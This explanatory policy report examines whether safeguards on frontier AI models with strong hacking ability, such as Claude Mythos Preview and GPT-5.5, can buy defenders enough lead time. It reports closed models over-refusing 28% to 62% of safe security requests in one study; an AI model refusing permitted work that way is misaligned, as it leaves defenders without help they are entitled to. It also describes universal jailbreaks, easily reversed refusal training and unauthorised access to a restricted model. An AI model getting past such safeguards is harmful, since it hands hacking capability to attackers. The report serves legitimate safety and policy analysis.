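# Whether release safeguards on frontier AI models can keep pace with the spread of hacking capability

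## Safeguards, routes of diffusion and lead time

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given date. In 2026 they became good enough at hacking to find unknown flaws in widely used software and to write working exploits, which are programs or inputs that use a flaw to gain unauthorized access. Developers limit what users can get from the models by training them to refuse some requests, screening traffic, checking users' identities, and sometimes keeping the strongest version for selected customers.

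How far these limits reach depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Whoever has the weights can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through a service run by the developer or a partner. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall them. Open-weight models have so far trailed the best closed ones but followed them. Limits on a closed model therefore protect only until attackers get the same ability some other way. Their practical value depends on whether the people who defend software can finish their work in that time.

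### Why hacking ability is dual-use

Attack and defence in computer security begin with the same piece of work, which is finding the flaw. As the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes, a model that can identify a vulnerability serves both the attacker who wants to exploit it and the defender who wants to patch it first. (The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.)

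Developers also cannot easily leave hacking ability out of a model. Anthropic did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, to hack. The company reports that the skill came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching. Measurements by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, fit this account. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of security tasks that models can finish unaided, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Figures from METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on general software work, imply a doubling every 4.2 months. The two rates are close, as one would expect if general improvements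 drove both, but trends based on a handful of models cannot prove a common cause.

The ability to carry out long tasks is also dual-use, because intruders and defenders can both use it to link small weaknesses together. When AISI had several frontier models look for weaknesses in a cloud computing system, one found a chain of five steps that would let an ordinary user reach other users' data. The search cost under £150, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the chain.

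*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) addresses where a model should stop helping, using 430 vulnerable pieces of software. For each one, a model receives three requests: to explain a flaw, to write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and to write an exploit. The researchers count explanations as safe and exploits as risky. Proofs of concept can be either, so three security experts rated each on a four-level scale by how much work would remain before an attacker could use it. The ratings do reflect how useful a proof of concept is to an attacker. When given one from the top level, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced working exploits for 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 without it. However, the experts gave identical ratings in only about half of all paired comparisons, and they agreed on whether a proof of concept was safe or risky 82% of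 the time.

The models were worse at drawing that line. Five of the seven closed models refused every unsafe request, but also 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The other two complied with some unsafe requests and were poor at telling low-risk proofs of concept from high-risk ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything, and their answers to unsafe requests passed the researchers' checks 59% to 64% of the time. A strict refusal policy therefore denies defenders a good deal of help, though they, like attackers, can get it from a less restricted model.

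### What each safeguard requires

Deployment-time safeguards are measures a developer applies before or at release to limit misuse. They act at different points between a model's training and the answer a user receives, and each requires control over something different.

Developers can filter hacking material out of the training data or try to make a trained model unlearn it. The Frontier Model Forum, in an earlier report on mitigations, is cautious about both methods, because a model may reconstruct a dangerous skill from harmless material, and modest further training may restore what it has unlearned. Removing hacking knowledge also removes knowledge useful for defence, since the same texts teach both.

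Refusal training changes how a model responds without removing the underlying ability. The developer trains the model on examples of requests it should decline, then rewards the answers that human or AI judges prefer. The resulting behavior is part of the weights, so anyone who has the weights can alter it.

A classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it classifies as dangerous. Some classifiers are general language models instructed to look for misuse, and others are models the developer has trained for the job. A third design, the probe, is a small program that reads the main model's internal activity as it works. Probes use little compute and barely slow the answer, but the developer usually has to retrain them for each new model. Every design works only if requests pass through machines where someone has installed the classifier and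 keeps it running.

Monitoring an account over time can expose a user whose requests each look innocent, but it requires usage records. Developers check identities partly to keep banned users from coming back. They also use these checks for staged access, giving a model or its less restricted version to vetted users first and to others later or never. The Frontier Model Forum lists several weaknesses in vetting. People can fabricate credentials or change employers, insiders at legitimate organisations may misuse their access, and small organisations may lack the resources to qualify.

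| Safeguard | What the developer must control | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data, unlearning | The training run | Remains, though further training can restore the knowledge |
| Refusal training | The weights | Remains until someone reverses it, which is often easy |
| Classifiers | The machines that run the model | Lost, except where a host chooses to add them |
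| Monitoring and account bans | Accounts and usage records | Lost for every privately run copy |
| Staged access and identity checks | Who may use which version | Lost |
| Repair of weaknesses, withdrawal of the model | Every copy in use | Lost |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes these losses as permanent. Safeguards hardly hindered the institute when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight models from 2026. A company that hosts such a model for customers can still put a classifier in front of it, but this doesn't affect copies running elsewhere. Publication also has advantages, some of them for security work. An organisation can run the model on its own machines without sending data to a provider, and no provider can change or withdraw it.

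Filtering and unlearning are the only entries in the table that might constrain a determined user of a published model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* mentions early evidence that removing certain data sources during training can keep a model from learning harmful skills while it retains harmless ones. How precisely this can work remained unclear, and hacking looks like a hard case because it is so close to ordinary programming.

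### Four routes of diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developer to others. The simplest route is an open-weight release, in which a developer publishes the weights of a model that performs as well as an earlier closed model. The time between the two releases is the open-weight lag. An open-weight release gives everyone access on the same known date, and that access is permanent.

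A jailbreak is a way of prompting the closed model itself that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across nearly all forbidden requests in a field. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the time of its trends report, which covers models up to October 2025. Of two leading systems released six months apart, one took an expert 10 minutes to jailbreak and the other more than 7 hours. Both figures concern biological misuse, which is among the best defended fields, and AISI often found it much easier to unlock other kinds of request. The institute suggests that a field with few harmless uses may be easier to block without hurting ordinary users. Hacking, however, has many harmless uses. A developer that learns of a jailbreak can fix it, so this route may close again.

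Attackers can steal a model's weights, or they can use the model through a stolen or fraudulently obtained account. Stolen weights give them a permanent copy, though they need suitable hardware to run it, while account access lasts only until the developer notices. Either kind of theft may stay secret, and defenders would then keep planning as if they still had time.

Hacking capability can also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers so that it acquires the other's abilities. The developer needs to be able to use the original model but does not need its weights. Capability can also spread through independent development, in which a rival company reaches the same level through its own research, without any contact with the original. That company may release its model with weaker safeguards or none.

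### Lead time as a comparison

Lead time is the period in which defenders can use a capability before attackers can use it without safeguards. It runs from the day defenders get access to the day on which the *earliest* of the four routes opens:

lead time = (earliest of open-weight release, jailbreak, theft, copying) − (defenders' first access)

Safeguards keep pace if this is at least as long as defenders need to find the flaws, write the fixes and get them installed.

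In a hypothetical case, a developer gives a new model to the companies that maintain some widely used network software on day 0, then releases it to the public behind classifiers on day 90. A universal jailbreak starts circulating on day 120. An equally able open-weight model appears on day 210, and a rival's poorly guarded model on day 270. Nobody steals the model. The lead time is 120 days, from the maintainers' first access to the jailbreak. The maintainers need 60 days to search their code, 30 to write and test fixes, and another 90 until most customers have installed them, for a total of 180 days, which is 60 more than they have.

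If the classifiers hold, the lead time rises to 210 days, when the open-weight model arrives, and the maintainers finish with 30 days to spare. Making the classifiers hold beyond day 210 adds no lead time. If the open-weight model arrived on day 150 instead, the maintainers would be 30 days short even with perfect classifiers. They could also close the original gap by cutting installation from 90 days to 30, which would reduce the time they need to 120 days, equal to the original lead time.

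In practice, lead time does not start or end on the same date for everyone. A jailbreak that takes an expert a day's work is available to a few people long before it is available to many. Defenders also get access at different times. In the example, a hospital that gets the model only at the public release has 30 days before the jailbreak, and the time it needs depends on how quickly it can update its equipment. One model therefore has many lead times, and an average would hide which defenders have the least time.

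### Earlier theory

Researchers had worked out much of this before the models existed. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, started from the falling price of training. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over \$1,000 in 2017 and about \$5 in 2021. They treat a model's performance *p* as a function of the money *i* that a developer spends on computing: *p* = *A*(*H*(*i*)). *H* converts money into computing operations and improves as chips get cheaper, while *A* converts operations into performance and improves with better algorithms.

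As hardware and algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also achieves more, so the biggest spenders move further ahead (the performance effect). Large developers will therefore usually be the first to reach a dangerous capability that appears at some threshold of performance, followed by mid-sized developers and eventually individuals. Pilz and colleagues call the interval before the capability reaches malicious users the critical period.

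In this model, the wait is the time the price takes to fall from the leader's budget to the follower's. If the price halved every six months, a developer with an eighth of the leader's budget would arrive three halvings, or 18 months, later. This figure is illustrative, as the paper gives no length for the critical period. According to the paper, the period lengthens if leaders keep raising their spending, while publication of the weights or industrial espionage can end it at once. The theory also gives some reason for hope, because leaders stay ahead and can use their stronger models to find vulnerabilities before weaker models exploit them, unless the field greatly favours attack.

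Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, moved the emphasis away from influencing which systems get built and how they spread, arguing that this becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows and obstructs good uses along with bad ones.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner named the interval the "adaptation buffer", a term AISI later borrowed. She argues that a government can monitor the most advanced systems by following the few developers able to pay for them, but that keeping one fixed ability out of circulation, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, requires increasingly intrusive enforcement because the ability gets cheaper every year. Toner concludes that permanent denial will fail and that society should use the delay to prepare.

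Toner's buffer begins earlier than lead time. It starts once people can clearly forecast the capability, possibly before any defender has a model to work with, because much of the preparation needs no AI, such as training the operators of critical infrastructure or planning for recovery after a large attack. Better forecasting therefore lengthens the buffer, as slower diffusion does. Toner wrote that open equivalents arrive after "months or years", and that tasks often move from a world-class computing cluster to a gaming laptop chip in only a couple of years. AISI measured an open-weight lag of 4 to 7 months for hacking in 2026, which is at the short end of that range. Toner had warned that the buffer might prove too short, or the necessary changes too hard to make in time.

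Pilz and colleagues give considerable weight, with conditions, to the advantage defenders get from a lead in AI. Toner is more doubtful, and thinks that using the newest model to defend against attacks made with older ones will work to some extent in some cases. That doubt is justified for software, because a better model can help find flaws and write fixes faster but cannot by itself make customers install them.

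### How AISI measures hacking ability

To say when one model has caught up with another, someone has to put both through the same tests. AISI uses two kinds. Its narrow tasks each examine one skill, such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), cryptography or the exploitation of a website. Typically the model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. For comparisons over time AISI uses 70 of these tasks, at four levels of difficulty:

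- 18 for technical non-experts, who have a technical background but limited security experience
- 25 for apprentices, with roughly one to three years in the field
- 19 for practitioners, with three to ten years
- 8 for experts, with more than ten years

The institute gives a model five attempts at each task and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The limit keeps results comparable across years but understates what the newest models can do. In 2026, AISI found that even under this limit, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, so the narrow tasks could no longer measure the limits of those models' abilities.

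A cyber range is a simulated computer network used to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", represents a company with about 20 machines on four subnetworks. The model starts with a foothold inside and must complete 32 steps in sequence to take over the network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The range is easier to attack than a well-run company network because, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it has no active defenders or defensive tools and does not penalise the model for actions that would set off an alarm. Completing the range therefore shows that a model can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has got it inside.

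AISI can measure a lag from either test by finding the earlier closed model whose results an open-weight model matches and counting the months between the two releases. The scores depend partly on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. In the trends report, two weeks of concentrated experiments on a scaffold raised one model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points, and AISI's best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. An open-weight model can therefore become better at hacking after its release without any change to its weights, so a lag measured at release may shrink later.

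Before April 2026, the best model on "The Last Ones" was Claude Opus 4.6, which completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. AISI then tested Claude Mythos Preview, which averaged 22 steps and took over the entire network in 3 of its 10 attempts.

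## Claude Mythos Preview: access for selected defenders only

Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos Preview since 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April but did not put it on general sale. It gave access to organisations that maintain widely used software, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, particularly its ability to write exploits. In the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports a new model's test results and risks, Anthropic states that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company still rated catastrophic risks as low. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's testers worried most about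 the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and combine those into complete attacks.

### Who got the model, and on what terms

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself. The other eleven are the cloud and software companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the device and chip makers Apple, Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. By 7 April, some partners had already worked with the model for several weeks, so their lead time began before the public knew it existed.

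Partners could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, to test finished programs without the source code, and to do penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Anthropic promised up to \$100 million in usage credits. After that, partners would pay \$25 per million tokens they sent to the model and \$125 per million it produced. The company also gave \$4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

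Within the programme, Anthropic watched for misuse but did not block it. Its probes sorted suspicious traffic into three categories:

- prohibited use, which almost never has an innocent purpose, such as writing a computer worm
- high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits
- dual use, such as looking for vulnerabilities

Blocking the second and third categories of use would have stopped much of the work the partners were there to do, so under Glasswing the main barrier between the model and an attacker was the limit on who could log in. For a general release, the company planned to block prohibited use and most high-risk dual use.

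### Unauthorised access from launch day

People outside the programme got past that barrier on the day of the announcement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of users in a private online chat group reached the model through a third-party vendor's environment. They had used it continuously since and still had access when Bloomberg reported it, about two weeks after launch, but had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks.

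Anthropic said on 22 April that it was investigating uninvited access to Claude Mythos Preview. It told PYMNTS that it had found no evidence of activity beyond its third-party vendors or of any effect on its own systems (*Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*).

Measured from the announcement, the partners had no lead time over these users. If the users had been attackers, the partners' only head start would have been the weeks of testing before launch, and for the next two weeks nobody in the programme would have known to hurry. The damage was limited partly by luck, because the users were not attackers, and partly because they were using a service and had no copy of the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

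### What Anthropic said the model could do

In the fullest account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that the model found thousands of serious zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under \$20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

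Mythos Preview improved most over earlier models at writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did it 181 times. But the test left out the browser's sandbox, which confines a compromised page, and nearly every success relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

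Carlini and colleagues also describe engineers without formal security training who asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. This may matter more for the spread of hacking ability than the age of the flaws, because the number of potential attackers no longer depends on how many people have security training.

Claude Mythos Preview could not build a working exploit for a flaw it had found in the software that isolates cloud customers from one another. Outside testers with an early version reported that it failed on a cyber range representing industrial equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured, fully updated sandbox.

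Few outsiders could check any of this in April. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic hashes of the reports, which would let others check later whether it had altered them. It also had contractors review 198 reports by hand, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of them.

### Was the danger overstated?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing". The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme a fantastic PR move and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If attackers could already do the same things with a model on general sale, withholding Mythos protected nobody. Schneier also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures whose details it would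 not release.

In June, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The group treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI attributed some of the disagreement about the model to several early comparisons that used a preliminary version, which scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The version that partners received was considerably stronger. Some of the tests were also too easy to show a difference.

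The evidence on finding flaws was weaker, because no benchmark was still hard enough to rank the best models. Epoch AI looked instead at the number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations had recorded, which was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing brought a surge of spending as well as a new model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl, and the lead developer saw no sign that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI judged that the model raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws mattered, both of which save human time.

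Schneier may therefore be largely right about discovery without undermining the case for restriction. Defenders outside the programme could already find many flaws with models on sale. Anthropic mainly withheld from the public the ability that attackers lacked, which was turning flaws into reliable exploits. The same finding makes Glasswing look less exceptional as help for defenders, since some of what partners gained came from the credits.

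### What the head start produced

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, 45 days after launch, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, and most partners had found hundreds each. The network company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed in total.

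The public record is better for open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and keeps a public count of what happened to the findings. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, records the totals of reports and patches for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) has the latest totals.

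| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects with reported vulnerabilities | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The November figures cover all Claude models, so the whole increase cannot be attributed to Mythos Preview. The share of reported flaws with a known patch rose from 6% to 12%, while the number without one tripled.

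In May, Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of patches. Most reports were less than 90 days old, and finders usually wait 90 days before publishing a flaw. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count is too low. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked the company to slow down. The first explanation no longer holds, because by late August every report in the May total was more than 90 days old. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those reports, about 60% of the reports would still lack a patch. Unannounced fixes and duplicate reports must account for part of this gap. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company stopped counting many reports in November after finding that they repeated others. Overload probably explains much of the rest. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and people first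 had to confirm that it was real.

That confirmation is slow. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates by November, about a sixth of the total, and judged 94% of them valid. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without this outside review, sometimes at their request. Maintainers get warnings sooner this way, but volunteers have to identify the false ones.

About five months into the programme, Garrity (2026) audited its records for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. He counted 202 fixed findings in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while Anthropic's summary page gave 421. For 18 of the flaws, a fix already existed when Anthropic sent its report. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity classes and the maintainers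 put 51.3%, a much wider gap than the contractors' 89% agreement in April would suggest. Maintainers know better whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, so their lower figure is probably the better guide to how much danger the programme removed. The early totals of "high- or critical-severity" flaws also look inflated wherever they rest on the model's own ratings.

Still, the fixes are real, and some are in widely used software. One closed a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website.

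### From fifty organisations to an application form

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They included suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. The company estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

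Mythos 5 followed a week later and was only modestly better at hacking than the Preview. Anthropic gave it to a small number of trusted partners, beginning with Glasswing members, and offered the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with safeguards that block hacking tasks. Access to Mythos 5 stopped when the US government imposed export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations once the government approved.

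*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a different kind of access that Anthropic tried in August. Business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested patches. They could not query the model directly, so they could not ask it for an exploit. Other security companies were to build the model into their tools in the same way.

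Since 6 October, security workers have been able to apply for more direct use of the newer models, starting with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
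| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

Applicants prove their identity, and Anthropic normally keeps records of what they do with the model. It aims to decide on applications for the lowest tier within two days. The US government helps review applications for the highest tier, and Anthropic is moving existing Glasswing members to that tier. The next model, Mythos 5.2, is open to vetted users on similar terms. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the model's price as \$8 and \$40 per million tokens, about a third of what the Preview cost.

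Those terms also show how far the original policy had shifted. In April Anthropic had contained the model's hacking abilities by not selling it, but by autumn it was relying on classifiers to contain such abilities. On a benchmark of complete attacks, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, and Opus 5.5, which is outside the restricted Mythos class, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off.

### Who was left out

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes Glasswing as limiting Mythos to a few major technology companies. This omits the Linux Foundation and the 40 or more other members, but the criticism has merit because the launch partners are among the organisations already best able to pay for security. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune that AI-driven attacks could fall hardest on smaller firms that cannot keep up. Anthropic wrote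 in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, when it had admitted about 200 organisations.

The best argument for choosing members selectively is that a few organisations maintain software that many others use. When Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw, all their users can install the fix, including a clinic that isn't a member of Glasswing. A few hundred well-chosen members can therefore protect far more people than the same number chosen at random. A clinic benefits less if it is slow to install updates, or if its weak point is a badly configured network or custom software.

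Anthropic can also say that outsiders had other tools. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own code. The August fund of \$35 million in credits for open-source security and the October tiers answer more of the objection, and independent researchers can now apply. But those steps came four to six months after launch, and that delay is a large part of any plausible lead time.

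Admitting members faster would also have been risky. Lindner thought that thousands of people at the first member companies probably had access, and that each new member made a leak more likely. The events of launch day support his view. The August arrangement balances access against the risk of leaks better than admitting more members would, because a small firm gets the scan without anyone there gaining unrestricted use of the model.

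### Restraint by one company

Anthropic's decision did not bind its competitors, and OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general release with identity checks for cyber work. No rule bound Anthropic either. It had acted outside its own safety policy and could have reversed the decision at any time. The company suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such projects, which would at least separate the choice of defenders from one firm's commercial interests.

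Glasswing could work without rivals' agreement as long as they were behind, and Epoch AI's estimate suggests that Anthropic's lead in exploit-writing was large enough to be useful. But if two companies reach the same capability at about the same time, neither can create much lead time alone, and the one that withholds its model gives up sales for little benefit.

The main question was therefore how long the lead would last. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic predicted that within 6 to 12 months many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models, and could release them without safeguards against misuse. That would put the arrival of these models between 2 December 2026 and 2 June 2027.

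At least one rival reached Mythos Preview's level of capability before access opened. In Anthropic's comparison for Mythos 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% on the benchmark of complete attacks, where Mythos Preview had scored 29.2%. The laboratories use different tasks, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but the gap is wide. However, GPT-6 Cyber is only one rival, not "many", and access to it is restricted, so it does little to help attackers.

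A release without safeguards would matter more, and it would most likely be an open-weight model. Counting AISI's open-weight lag of 4 to 7 months from 7 April gives a date between early August and early November 2026, before the window opened. But Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead. Adding Epoch AI's 7 months to account for this moves the estimate to between March and June 2027, which fits the forecast well, but the wide margin around those 7 months makes this a rough guess.

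The open-source maintainers needed much longer than either estimate allows. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of known patches grew by about three a day. At that pace, the 4,458 reports without a known patch would take nearly four years to clear, even if Anthropic sent no more. Some of these reports are false alarms or already have unannounced fixes, but that would have to be true of most of them for the maintainers to finish by June 2027.

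## GPT-5.5: public release with identity checks for cyber work

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The two models were about equally good at hacking in AISI's tests. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 through ChatGPT or OpenAI's API, with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. OpenAI relaxed those safeguards for security workers who proved their identity.

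### Vetting the user as well as the request

OpenAI had started this programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a defender or an attacker. Because of this ambiguity, restrictions meant for attackers had also obstructed honest security work. Verified users would get fewer refusals, but they still could not use the models to steal data, make malware or test systems without permission. OpenAI expected many models with hacking ability, including open-weight ones, to become widely available soon, and it wanted defenders to have its best tools first.

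A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced more tiers and, for the highest, GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refused fewer requests and could analyse compiled programs without their source code. The company wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted this with Anthropic's much narrower release.

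The contrast was weaker for large organisations. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations as early participants, five of which were also launch partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing: Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. OpenAI's approach mattered more for the smaller firms and independent researchers who could apply without an invitation.

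Individuals must pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves at sign-in that the account's owner is present. OpenAI disables passwords and text-message codes on these accounts. Anyone who does not meet the requirements returns to the standard safeguards.

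An administrator must apply on behalf of the whole organisation. OpenAI asks what security work the organisation does, how it plans to use the models and which account it will use. A large contract does not guarantee approval. An approved organisation may test only systems it owns or has explicit permission to test, and may not pass its access on to customers.

The security keys make it harder for an outsider to take over a verified account, which is worth more to an attacker than an ordinary one. They don't stop an approved employee from misusing the model. To detect such misuse, OpenAI depends on seeing what its users do.

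### One request at three levels

By May OpenAI offered three levels of access to its GPT-5.5 models. The default version had standard safeguards. Verified defenders could use the same model with fewer refusals, and a smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refused least. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5.

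OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how trusted access changes the model's response. A user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, to check that a fix has worked. By default, the model declines or a classifier blocks the exchange. If the model answers, it offers safer help, such as a tool that checks whether the user's version is affected. With trusted access, the model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable program to test it on.

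The user then asks the model to run the exploit against a live server. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines and offers to help check systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepares the attack and confirms on a test system that it works.

Nothing in the second request shows who owns the server. At the highest level, OpenAI therefore has to decide from what it already knows about the user, and a vetting mistake would do much more harm there than at the default level. The first request is for a proof of concept, and the security experts in *CyberDualEval* often disagreed about that kind of work. Vetting lets OpenAI answer such requests differently for different users without classifying every one correctly from its wording.

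### Use that OpenAI cannot see

Some business customers have zero data retention, which means OpenAI does not keep their requests or the models' answers. Others use the models through another company's platform, where OpenAI may not know who is asking, what system they are working on or why. In April, OpenAI warned that it might limit its permissive models in both situations.

A permissive model answers requests that a stricter one would block, so much of the protection has to come from reviewing usage records. Without these records, OpenAI would have to rely mostly on the applicant's promise and could not tell, for example, if a tester had moved on to somebody else's network.

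Customers may have good reason to want no record of their requests, which can describe weaknesses they have not yet fixed. By November OpenAI was letting some of these customers use its newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, with zero data retention if they set up a separate arrangement called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI also accepted requests sent by software only from network addresses on an approved list.

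### GPT-5.5 against Mythos Preview

AISI gave GPT-5.5 its narrow hacking tasks, by then 95 of them, and its simulated company network, "The Last Ones". The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the results:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on expert tasks | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| Complete takeovers of "The Last Ones" | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

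The gap of 2.8 percentage points on expert tasks is within the margin of error. Ten attempts at the network are also too few to rank the models. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5 and from about 7% to 65% for Mythos Preview. Both completed around 22 of the 32 steps on average. The previous generation scored clearly lower on the expert tasks, with GPT-5.4 at 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 48.6%.

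Like Mythos Preview before it, GPT-5.5 failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. Both models got stuck in the ordinary office computers between them and the industrial equipment, so the test showed little about whether they could attack the equipment itself.

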